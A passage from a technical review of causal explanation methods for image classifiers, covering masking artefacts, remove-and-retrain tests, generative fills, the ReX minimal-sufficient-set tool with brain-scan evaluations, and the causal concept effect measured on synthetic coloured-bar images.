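| MNIST, 4 patches | 0.351 | 0.318 | 0.127 | 0.242 |
| MNIST, 6 patches | 0.358 | 0.341 | 0.142 | 0.277 |
| MNIST, 8 patches | 0.353 | 0.343 | 0.151 | 0.308 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 patches | 0.177 | 0.138 | −0.113 | −0.053 |
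| Fashion-MNIST, 6 patches | 0.193 | 0.173 | −0.159 | 0.053 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 patches | 0.163 | 0.142 | −0.196 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR, 20% of pixels | 0.078 | −0.017 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR, 30% of pixels | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR, 40% of pixels | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.088 | −0.005 |

The causal selector has the best value in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is post-hoc accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with six patches, where L2X scores 96.3% and the causal selector 95.6%. That gap means little because it is smaller than the causal selector's standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs, but the same is true of several of the selector's narrow wins. Its lead over L2X is clearest on CIFAR with 30% and 40% of the pixels visible. However, every method does poorly on CIFAR, where 60% accuracy is not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

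### What the objective and the metrics measure

The training objective does not quite follow from the theory. With its sign reversed, the quantity that Panda and colleagues minimise is a cross-entropy, and

cross-entropy = H(Y | X_rest) + mismatch.

The mismatch is the average relative entropy between the true probabilities P(Y | X_rest) and the classifier's output on the zero-filled image. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. L2X minimizes a cross-entropy, which is safe because the corresponding conditional entropy can't exceed it. Panda and colleagues maximize theirs, but the conditional entropy can still be small when the cross-entropy is large.

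Suppose that hiding one patch of a digit makes 3 and 8 equally likely, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. The cross-entropy is then 1 bit, all of it real uncertainty. Now suppose that hiding a different patch, in an empty corner, leaves no doubt about the digit, but the unusual input causes the classifier to give the original label a probability of only 0.01. The cross-entropy is then 6.6 bits, all of it mismatch. Training would select the corner, even though its causal strength according to the formula is 0. Mismatch can exceed the real uncertainty in this way because it has no upper limit, whereas the real uncertainty between two classes is at most 1 bit.

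There is some evidence that this happens with photographs. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared a search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score with a search for the smallest region that preserves it. The removal search produced more artefacts, especially with a plain grey fill. Chang and colleagues suspect that lowering the score is too easy, because their classifier had 999 other labels and many odd arrangements of pixels will push the prediction towards one of them.

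The same loss can be interpreted more simply, without an independence assumption. Apart from a term that the selector cannot affect, it equals the average relative entropy between the classifier's output on the full image and its output on the masked one. The selector therefore learns which k patches change the output most when blanked. Blanking patches is a real intervention on the image file, though its result depends on what replaces them. This interpretation seems to justify the method better than the relative entropy distance does.

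The selector trains on images without the selected patches, so it learns to find necessary patches, but both metrics keep only the selected patches and therefore test whether they are sufficient. With k = 1, if either a wheel or a handlebar is enough for the classifier's prediction, the selector would learn to overlook the wheel, although the wheel alone would pass the post-hoc test. If the classifier needs both cues, the selector would learn to pick one of them, which would fail the test on its own. The high scores on digits suggest that necessary and sufficient patches are largely the same there, which is plausible for such simple images. Panda and colleagues report no test in which they remove the selected patches, although they train the selector to find patches whose removal matters.

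L2X nearly always scores lower, which is odd because it does train on keeping patches. One possible explanation is that the causal selector trains against the original classifier with zero-filling, which the metrics also use, while L2X trains its selector against its own predictor. The causal selector's advantage may come from this match rather than from the causal objective. Training a selector on the original classifier to keep informative patches instead of hiding them could test this, but the comparison does not include such a selector.

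Panda and colleagues calculate the "average causal effect" by comparing selected patches with random ones, both on a blank background. The usual definition would compare the output with a patch present and with it absent, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Their value therefore depends on how informative the random patches are. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.193 to 0.163 when they went from six patches to eight, even though post-hoc accuracy rose. This is probably because eight random patches are more likely than six to show enough of the shoe, not because the selected patches lost influence. The metric is useful for checking that a method beats chance, which Grad-CAM failed to do on Fashion-MNIST, but it should not be read as the size of an effect.

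The more recent *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores necessity and sufficiency together. It divides an image into regions and picks a rival label, such as "coot" for a photograph of a goose. A set of regions scores well if removing it changes the output from "goose" to "coot" and if the set alone still yields "goose". At each step, the algorithm adds the region that raises the score most, and it stops when the label changes. Because the score is a sum, a high value on one test can make up for a low value on the other, so the selected set need not be both necessary and sufficient.

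Many networks depend on one cue, such as a swan's head, and fail when it is hidden, even if the neck and wings are still visible. Further training on images with the selected region filled in raised one large model's accuracy by 5.7% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and by 18% on a set of unusual renderings of the same kinds of objects. This is indirect evidence that the regions mattered to the model, since training on partly hidden images can help for other reasons.

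### Black patches as evidence

All of these tests assume that masking a patch is equivalent to removing it. Chang and colleagues thought zero-filling acceptable only for simple images with a constant background, such as MNIST. Even on MNIST it is not neutral, because zero means black, the background colour, in the raw files, so masking a patch erases any ink in it. Erasing the left-hand strokes of an 8 produces something close to a 3. The empty left side of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, but filling that side with zeros leaves the image unchanged, so no method based on zero-filling can identify it as a cause.

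Blacking out patches of a photograph adds black squares, which a classifier can treat as objects. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. After they had removed half of each image at random, the predictions clustered on a few labels unrelated to the photographs, among them "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network labelled a picture of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, which the mask resembles. The labels changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

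Covering image regions with a fill colour can make an explanation little better than a random one. LIME, a popular tool, scores regions by covering them in many combinations and fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the top-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than random selections would. When they removed the top-ranked regions, the label changed about equally often whether the ranking came from LIME on the same network, LIME on another network or a random number generator.

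A vision transformer can run on an incomplete set of patch tokens, so Jain and colleagues masked patches by deleting their tokens. The transformer then kept its original label through much more masking, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the original. LIME's rankings now clearly outperformed random ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked photographs that mislead a ResNet-50 but not a transformer that drops the masked tokens.

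Deleting tokens removes the black square, but the remaining tokens carry their positions, so the network can still use the outline of the gap. If that outline follows a bicycle, it could reveal that the missing object is a bicycle. The technique also doesn't help with convolutional networks or systems that accept only complete images. Using a transformer without deleting the tokens isn't enough. When Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a transformer changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible.

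Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes much less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its output scores z to Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the full image. With two labels, only six numbers need fitting, and any local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global one. A separate adjustment for each masking rate works better than a single one. On brain scans, the correction improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP.

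The target of this correction is questionable, though, because the adjusted output is meant to match the original label whatever the mask covers. If the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" may be a reasonable response to the rest of the image, but the fitting procedure counts it as an error. With only six numbers, the correction cannot undo every such response, so it mainly removes a general drift towards one label. It will still shrink some real effects along with the artefacts. The explanation also describes the adjusted classifier rather than the one in use.

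### Remove and retrain

If masked images are unfamiliar to a network, one can train a new network on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used this idea in ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of methods that rank pixels by importance. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. A better ranking should lead to a larger drop in accuracy.

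Their control experiment shows how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are replaced is due to the network not having been trained on such images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a ResNet-50 trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network could not use it.

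Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each ranking and masking level. Plain gradients and two refinements of them did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random. All the gradient methods had appeared to work when the networks were not retrained.

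ROAR is seriously limited as a test of reliance because it retrains the network, and the retrained network is not the one being explained. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies entirely on the metal token in the corner of the scan, and an explanation method correctly highlights the token. ROAR removes the token from all scans and trains a new network, which learns to detect pneumonia from the lungs and may do almost as well. If so, accuracy hardly falls, and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that redundant features can hide an effect. They recommend removing pixels in stages, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. In the pneumonia case, accuracy would drop when the lungs were removed, which is not evidence about whether the original classifier relied on the token.

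The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the mask. Jethani and colleagues point out that if a selector encodes the label in its choice of pixels, the retrained network can learn to decode it.

A third problem is that the shape of a mask affects accuracy even when the area removed is the same. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using an explanation to choose the pixels. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, which a rectangle removes as well.

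ROAR therefore favours blurry maps. Song and colleagues smoothed the maps of several explanation methods with a standard blur filter before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant meant to correct such distortions. The same bias may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

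Jain and colleagues instead retrained a ResNet once, with a random half of the patches blacked out, and explained that network rather than the original. The retrained network's predicted label flipped less easily, and LIME's rankings became distinguishable from random ones. The objection to ROAR, that it examines the wrong network, does not apply to this method if the retrained network is also the one put into use, but it does apply if the classifier is already in service.

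### Filling the gap with generated content

The remaining option is to make the masked image look normal. Chang and colleagues define the output without a region r as an average over everything that could plausibly be there,

P(c | x_rest) = E[P(c | x_rest, x_r)],

with the content x_r drawn from a generative model that has the rest of the image as its input. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of staying visible. It samples masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps with the generator and adjusts the probabilities until a small set of visible pixels preserves the class score. This takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor, whereas a trained selector needs a single pass.

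To compare fills, Chang and colleagues drew a box around the selected pixels, enlarged its contents to full size and ran the classifier on the result. The score combines the size of the box with the probability of the class, and lower is better. FIDO scored 0.84 with grey filling, 0.77 with blur, 0.73 with random colours and −0.02 with their strongest generator. A more common test checks whether a box around the selected pixels matches a box that people drew around the object. On that test, the strongest generator did worse than grey filling, with errors on 57.0% of images compared with 53.1%. They reply that a small set of decisive pixels need not fill a box around the whole object, which is fair, but it also means that the more common test cannot confirm the improvement.

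Realistic fills reduce the artefacts, but learned fills still bring back correlations. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted part of the net around it, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this context matters to the classifier. The visible net may instead have led the generator to fill the gap with something fish-like, although this effect was probably small because the generators of 2018 mostly continued nearby textures. Better generators reproduce more of the correlations, so they could make the method a worse measure of what the classifier relies on, although Chang and colleagues expected it to improve along with generative models.

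*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) also objects to generative fills, but on the grounds that they constrain the explanation too much. It combines FIDO with knockoffs, a statistical technique that produces synthetic stand-ins for the original features.

The formulas behind Panda and colleagues' method imply two ways of filling hidden patches, neither of which uses black. The conditional entropy H(Y | X_rest) implies filling them with the output of an ideal generator, based on the visible patches. The relative entropy distance implies filling each hidden patch independently of everything else, for example with the patch at the same position in another photograph chosen at random. Only the second method breaks the link between a patch and its surroundings, but it produces a collage of unrelated photographs, which is probably as unlike the classifier's training images as a photograph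 with black squares.

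## Finding the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a prediction

Some methods search each photograph separately for the fewest pixels that still produce its label, whereas a selector learns from thousands of images which patches to choose. These methods take their definitions from the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular event, such as one forest fire, rather than average effects, such as the average effect of dropping matches.

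### Actual causes, explanations and responsibility

The simplest test in this theory is the but-for test, by which a match caused a forest fire if the forest would not have burned without it. The test fails when another cause would have been enough on its own. Chockler and Halpern describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match is enough to burn it. Removing just one match would not have prevented the fire, so neither match counts as a cause under the test.

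Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition applies the test to sets of events. A set is an actual cause if its events and the outcome all happened, changing the whole set would have prevented the outcome, and changing only part of it would not have. The two matches together meet these conditions. An analyst may also hold other variables at their actual values during the test, which matters when variables influence each other. Chockler and colleagues treat pixels as independent, so they can ignore this part.

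They define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning that these pixels alone produce the original label and no smaller part of the set does. They prove that in an image with every pixel masked, the masking of such a set is an actual cause of the original label being missing. By the same reasoning, an actual cause of the label in the photograph is a necessary set, which is a minimal set whose masking removes the label. If either a wheel or a handlebar is enough for "bicycle", each is a separate explanation, but the actual cause in the photograph is the pair, as with the two matches.

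A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. The same rule applies to larger parts of an image. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient alone has a responsibility of 1, and each part in a smallest sufficient set of five has a responsibility of 1/5.

Computing an explanation exactly is intractable. One run of the classifier shows whether a set of pixels is sufficient, but whether it is minimal depends on all its subsets, and a set of 40 pixels has about a trillion. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. An image can also have a very large number of explanations. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* gives the example of a completely green image and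 a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. Any half of the pixels is then an explanation, so a 16-pixel image has 12,870 explanations.

### How ReX searches

Chockler and colleagues therefore approximate. Their tool, ReX, needs only the classifier's outputs, and works as follows:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles, called superpixels.
2. Run the classifier with each combination of superpixels visible and the rest masked. There are 15 combinations, but one is the whole image, which leaves 14 to test.
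3. Give each superpixel a responsibility based on the smallest combination that needs it and keeps the label.
4. Split the superpixels in the smallest successful combination into four again, and repeat. If two superpixels are needed together, keep one visible while splitting the other, then swap.
5. Stop when a superpixel has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Share each superpixel's responsibility equally among its pixels, and average the results over 20 random starting splits.
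7. Starting from a blank image, restore pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

The last step guarantees that the result is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. The number of classifier runs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels.

In an invented example, an 8 × 8 pixel image shows a bicycle, and the classifier returns "bicycle" only if the whole handlebar and the whole front wheel are visible. The handlebar covers two pixels at the upper left, and the wheel covers six at the lower left. The first split happens to produce equal quarters, with A and B at the top and C and D at the bottom. Further splits divide A into A1 to A4 and C into C1 to C4.

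| Area being split | Kept visible | Smallest combination that gives "bicycle" | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Nothing | A and C | ½ each, 0 for B and D |
| A | C | A4 | 1, 0 for the rest of A |
| C | A | C1 and C3 | ½ each, 0 for the rest of C |

This takes 42 runs of the classifier, while testing every possible mask would take 2⁶⁴. The smallest rectangles have four pixels each, so splitting stops. Counting only these rectangles, each pixel in A4 gets ¼ and each pixel in C1 and C3 gets ⅛. The last step restores A4 first, then the pixels of C1 and C3, and the label returns after at most 12 pixels.

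The true explanation has only eight pixels. The extra pixels are there because they happened to share a rectangle with the handlebar or the wheel. With other random splits, they would often fall into rectangles with no responsibility, so averaging moves them down the ranking. The values remain rough (by the exact definition, all eight pixels have a responsibility of 1/8), but ReX uses them only to rank the pixels.

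The search assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important superpixels. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can fail, especially for images designed to fool a classifier, but say they do not see it happen in practice. A more common problem is that superpixels can have equal responsibility. If the object is in the middle of the image and all four quarters are needed, the first split does not narrow the search, and ReX has to start again with a different split.

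### Comparison with other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three networks: ResNet50, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. They used photographs from ImageNet and from Pascal VOC and ECSSD, two collections in which people had outlined the objects. They made a fourth collection by inserting patches into ImageNet photographs without changing the predicted label.

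The other tools produce rankings or heat maps, not minimal sets, so the same greedy extraction turned each of their rankings into a sufficient set. The table gives the average size of these sets on ImageNet. RISE ranks pixels by randomly masking the image many times. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values.

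| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX also found the smallest sets on the other three collections with all three networks. It took about 6 seconds per image, including the extraction, compared with about 4 seconds for Grad-CAM.

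However, ReX optimises for size. It builds its ranking by running the network on mostly masked images and rewarding small combinations of pixels that keep the label, and the comparison then measures how few pixels each ranking needs to restore the label. Grad-CAM never runs the network on a masked image. Every set in the comparison is sufficient, so ReX's lead shows that it is good at finding small sufficient sets. The lead is much weaker evidence that ReX's ranking better reflects what the network relies on in the full photograph.

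The photographs with inserted patches provide a more independent check, because a patch that leaves the label unchanged should not be part of the explanation. With ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP, which had the largest sets in the comparison, scored 92% with each of the three networks. This suggests that the patches cover about 8% of a typical image and that randomly chosen pixels would also score about 92%. ReX is therefore only about 5 percentage points better than chance, and LIME and Grad-CAM appear to be slightly worse than chance.

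ReX's agreement with the human outlines is mixed. On Pascal VOC with ResNet50, 64% of ReX's explanation fell inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and 30% for LIME. On ECSSD with the same network, ReX had 62%, behind Grad-CAM with 67% and LIME with 65%. At least one other tool also beat ReX on ECSSD with each of the other two networks. Chockler and colleagues argue that ReX's sets are smaller, so fewer pixels in total fall outside the outline. On ECSSD with ResNet50, these pixels make up roughly 1.6% of the image for ReX and 2.8% for Grad-CAM. Neither measure is a good test of faithfulness, because a correct explanation of a classifier that relies on the background should fall outside the outline.

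### Deletion curves and the starfish

Two other common measures use the whole ranking. An insertion curve plots the network's confidence in the original label as pixels are restored to a blank image in order of importance. A good ranking should raise the confidence early, which gives a large area under the curve. A deletion curve starts from the full photograph and plots the confidence as pixels are masked in the same order, so a small area is supposed to be better. Chockler and colleagues divide both areas by the confidence on the full photograph, so the insertion value can exceed 1 if part of the image produces more confidence than the whole image does.

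ReX had the best insertion value in 7 of the 12 combinations of network and collection, including all four with ResNet50. With the vision transformer, LIME did better than ReX on all four collections; on ImageNet, LIME had 0.73 and ReX had 0.69. On deletion, where lower values are better, ReX was far from the best. Its value on ImageNet with ResNet50 was 0.34, while GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, had 0.10.

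Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion curves are misleading when an image contains several sufficient explanations. In their example, a photograph of a starfish has an insertion value of 0.97, which is good, and a deletion value of 0.32, which looks poor. ReX's map of the starfish has four separate peaks, and each one yields a set of pixels that is enough for "starfish". Masking the first set leaves the other three, so the confidence stays high as many more pixels are masked, even though the ranking is right. A bison photograph that had only one important region had a deletion value of 0.1.

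A high deletion value therefore need not mean a bad ranking. This argument does not explain the gap between the tools, though, because GradientSHAP was tested on the same photographs, with the same backup explanations. Chockler and colleagues suggest that the value is low in such cases only if pixels are deleted almost at random after the first explanation, which breaks up the others too. That is plausible, since gradient methods tend to select scattered pixels, and scattered holes can disrupt a network's prediction without removing any particular object. If so, a low deletion value partly measures damage to the image. It still matters whether the selected pixels are necessary, which deletion curves are meant to test, because insertion tests only sufficiency, the property ReX searches for.

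### Several sufficient sets in one photograph

The starfish is not unusual. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* presents MultEX, which searches ReX's responsibility map for further explanations. It places a circular window at a random position and shows the network only the pixels inside. If the network does not give the original label, MultEX enlarges the window a few times and then moves it towards areas of higher responsibility. Once the network gives the original label, MultEX removes the unneeded pixels. Finally, it keeps as many of the resulting pixel sets as it can without exceeding a chosen limit on the overlap between them.

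MultEX found at least two non-overlapping explanations of ResNet50's label for about 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, and most often three. Many of these explanations produced the label with low confidence. When each had to reach at least 90% of the original confidence, 48% of the photographs still had two or more, so masking one explanation would leave another that produces the label with nearly the original confidence.

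Further explanations can also reveal errors that the first one does not. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sets that MultEX found included part of the racket, and each had a confidence of 0.23. A third contained only part of the player's shorts, and its confidence was slightly higher, at 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would have concluded that the network recognises rackets. The third set shows that the network can also produce this label from something that merely accompanies rackets, but it does not show that the shorts affected the label while the racket was visible.

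### What a small patch tells a person

A sufficient patch shows that this network returns this label for these pixels on this background. This is much weaker than sufficiency in logic. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives the example of Greg, an applicant who passed the entrance exam and has work experience. These facts are a sufficient reason for his admission if he would be admitted whatever his other characteristics were. A patch on a blank background carries no such guarantee. Restoring just a few more of the image's own pixels may change the label, as it did when the ladybug was relabeled as a newt.

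*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) takes a middle way by requiring that the prediction stay similar with high probability when the other features vary as they do in real data. This is more informative than a test with one fill, but it needs a model of the data, and such models bring in correlations. Chockler and colleagues chose the weaker definition partly because requiring a set of pixels to be enough whatever the other pixels are gives less intuitive results for images.

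The size of the patch is hard to interpret too. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average explanation covered about 5% of the image for some of the largest networks and about 25% for the Inception networks, an older convolutional family. The locations also differed. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets, so identical sets score 1. It averaged only 0.14 to 0.30 between the best networks of the five families.

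Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, and they worry about large networks that make confident predictions from so little of the image. They also note that nearly every masked image is unlike the training data, so a network can only have a small explanation if it works well on such images. A small set could therefore indicate a weakness or a strength, and its size alone cannot show which. The figures of 17% for the vision transformer and 3.3% for ResNet50 do not show that the transformer uses five times as much of the object.

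A small patch that is enough for a prediction can leave out much of what affects the network's confidence. Kelly and Chockler found that sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, while sets that were both sufficient and necessary and also reproduced the network's original confidence covered about 53%. For the photograph of a washbasin, a set that was both sufficient and necessary gave a confidence of 0.76, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. Reproducing exactly 0.6 took 82% of the image, because some of the pixels outside the smaller set counted against the label.

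The pixels left after masking can be more informative than the patch. When Kelly and Chockler masked the sufficient and necessary pixels in a photograph of a colobus monkey, mainly around the muzzle, ResNet50's label changed to "guenon", another monkey. Apparently the muzzle helped identify the kind of monkey, while the rest of the picture was enough to identify the animal as a monkey.

For a person checking a classifier, a sufficient patch in an unexpected place is more useful than one in the expected place. If a patch of shorts is enough for the classifier to predict "racket", that is a reason to investigate. A patch on the racket itself is only mildly reassuring, because another patch elsewhere may also be enough.

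### Brain scans

In *MRxaI* (2023, presented at a workshop in 2025), Blake, Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on a network that detects brain tumours. They started with 3,929 MRI slices from 110 patients, in which a radiologist had outlined the tumours. They left out slices without a tumour and slices where the network had missed it, then compared each tool's explanation with the radiologist's outline.

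| Tool | Overlap with the outline (Dice) | Separate regions per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

Some of the failures have simple causes. RISE's random masks left 77% of the masked scans with the label "tumour", so the tool had too few changed predictions to learn from. LIME's segments did not follow the anatomy on these scans. Blake and colleagues left nearly all settings at their defaults, and other settings might have narrowed the gap. They also tested only one network on one data set.

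In brain scans, ReX sometimes highlighted an eyeball as the explanation for a network's prediction. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a page by CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare, shows a scan that the network correctly classified as having a tumour, but for which ReX's explanation was the eye. According to CHAI, this flaw is common in brain imaging and led to skull stripping, in which developers digitally remove the eyes and skull from scans before training.

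The eyeball example also shows a weakness in the comparison. If the network reacts to the eye, a faithful explanation doesn't overlap with the tumour and gets the worst possible score, while a tool that always highlights bright spots in the brain might score well. A high average overlap is good evidence for ReX only if the network mostly relies on the tumour, and the explanations were supposed to show whether it does.

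*3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to three-dimensional scans and tried it on a network that detects strokes. The paper acknowledges that what counts as a meaningful way to mask a medical image is still open to debate.

Masking can do little to explain the answer "no tumour". In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues published a method that uses ReX's explanations to make counterfactual images, which are versions of a scan that the network labels as diseased but that stay as close as possible to the original. The method first runs ReX on the training scans that the network labels as diseased. For a new scan labelled healthy, it finds the most similar of these training scans and collects the pixel values in its explanation. It then places a small rectangle on the new scan, at the position of that explanation, and changes the value of each pixel inside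 step by step towards the nearest collected value. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. Finally, it smooths the edges.

Other methods train a generative model to turn healthy scans into diseased ones, which makes it hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. Kelly and colleagues compared their method with two of these on 560 brain slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions. An attempt succeeded if the label changed and the new image stayed within a chosen distance of the original. With sets that were both sufficient and necessary, their method succeeded on 85% of the brain slices and 67% of the skin photographs at fairly small distances, outperforming both generative models. When larger changes were allowed, the generative models succeeded more often on the skin photographs, but they often altered the whole picture. One also produced images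 that were nearly all alike.

The edits retain little of the explanation, although Kelly and colleagues describe them as built from causal evidence. The method keeps only a sorted list of pixel values and discards their arrangement, so it transfers a range of brightness or colour but not the shape of a tumour. The comparison also lacks a control that moves the same rectangle towards values from outside the explanation, which would show whether the explanation matters at all. The edited image is still a valid test of the network, because it shows that a small local change is enough to alter the diagnosis. If that change looks nothing like disease, Kelly and colleagues count it as a useful discovery about the classifier. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images helpful.

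## Measuring the causal effect of a concept where the right answer is known

Nobody knows what a brain-tumour network relies on, so agreement with a radiologist's outline cannot prove an explanation right. If a computer program generates the images, an experimenter can measure a concept's true effect by regenerating each image with only that concept changed and comparing the classifier's outputs on the two versions. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues used such images to test estimates of their measure, the causal concept effect (CaCE), and to compare it with two correlation-based scores.

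### The definition

The structural causal model behind the measure has two equations:

(C₀, …, C_k) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, …, C_k, ε_I)

Here g is the process that makes the image, and h determines which concepts are present. The noise term ε_C covers whatever makes concepts occur together, such as the kind of street, and ε_I stands for all remaining details. The effect of C₀ on a classifier f is

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

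The subscript g shows that the value depends on how the images are generated. Without the do-operators, the formula gives the conditional difference.

Some concepts have more than two values. For an image whose colour is b, out of N possible colours, Goyal and colleagues compare b with every alternative:

CaCE(C₀, f, b) = (1/N) Σ_{n ≠ b} (E[f(I) | do(C₀ = n)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = b)]).

The sum has N − 1 terms, so dividing by N gives slightly less than the average. If there are also more than two labels, f(I) is a list of probabilities, and when one rises, others fall. They therefore average the absolute change in probability over the labels. With ten labels this average cannot exceed 0.2, because even when one label loses all its probability to another, only two of the ten probabilities change by 1.

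The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed. In the model, no concept causes another, since they are all generated from h. Some later studies drop this assumption. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) examines a classifier that predicts whether a face is young, using a causal model in which some concepts affect others. Setting "young" to 0 in this model also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so the measured effect includes the effect of grey hair on the classifier's output. The original measure would keep hair colour fixed, which brings it closer to measuring reliance on the concept itself. For a concept like age, though, it is hard to say what is left to change if hair, wrinkles and glasses must stay the same.

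### Coloured bars

The simplest test pictures each contain one bar, either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. Goyal and colleagues trained a small network to classify the bar's orientation, using collections of pictures in which colour and orientation were correlated to different degrees. To measure the true effect of colour, they redrew every test picture with the bar in the other colour, keeping its position and width the same, and averaged the change in the network's score.

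| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Conditional difference | Same, if colour were ignored | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth column is calculated for a hypothetical classifier that always gets the orientation right and ignores colour. The calculation assumes equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, and the same colour split in the test and training pictures. With the 60/40 split, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so this classifier's average score for "horizontal" differs by 0.20 between the colours. The conditional differences that Goyal and colleagues measured are all close to the values in this column, although the true effect rises from 0 to 0.58.

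For an accurate classifier, the conditional difference therefore mostly reflects the make-up of the dataset. With the 99/1 split, it would be 0.98 for the hypothetical colour-blind classifier and 1.00 for one that uses only colour, so it barely distinguishes two opposite ways of doing the task.

Another bar experiment used a 90/10 split. With enough training pictures, the network made the same prediction whatever the bar's colour, so the true effect of colour was 0. A strong correlation in the training data therefore does not necessarily make the network rely on colour. The TCAV score was still 1.0, the same as with the 99/1 split, where the network did rely on colour.

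Both correlational scores rank the four classifiers in the table correctly, apart from a tie in TCAV, because reliance happened to grow with the correlation. Adding the 90/10 classifier breaks this order. If this classifier is accurate, its conditional difference should be about 0.80, higher than the 0.69 for the 99/50 classifier. But its true effect is 0, while the 99/50 classifier's is 0.39. TCAV also ranks these two in the wrong order.

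### Two estimators built on an autoencoder

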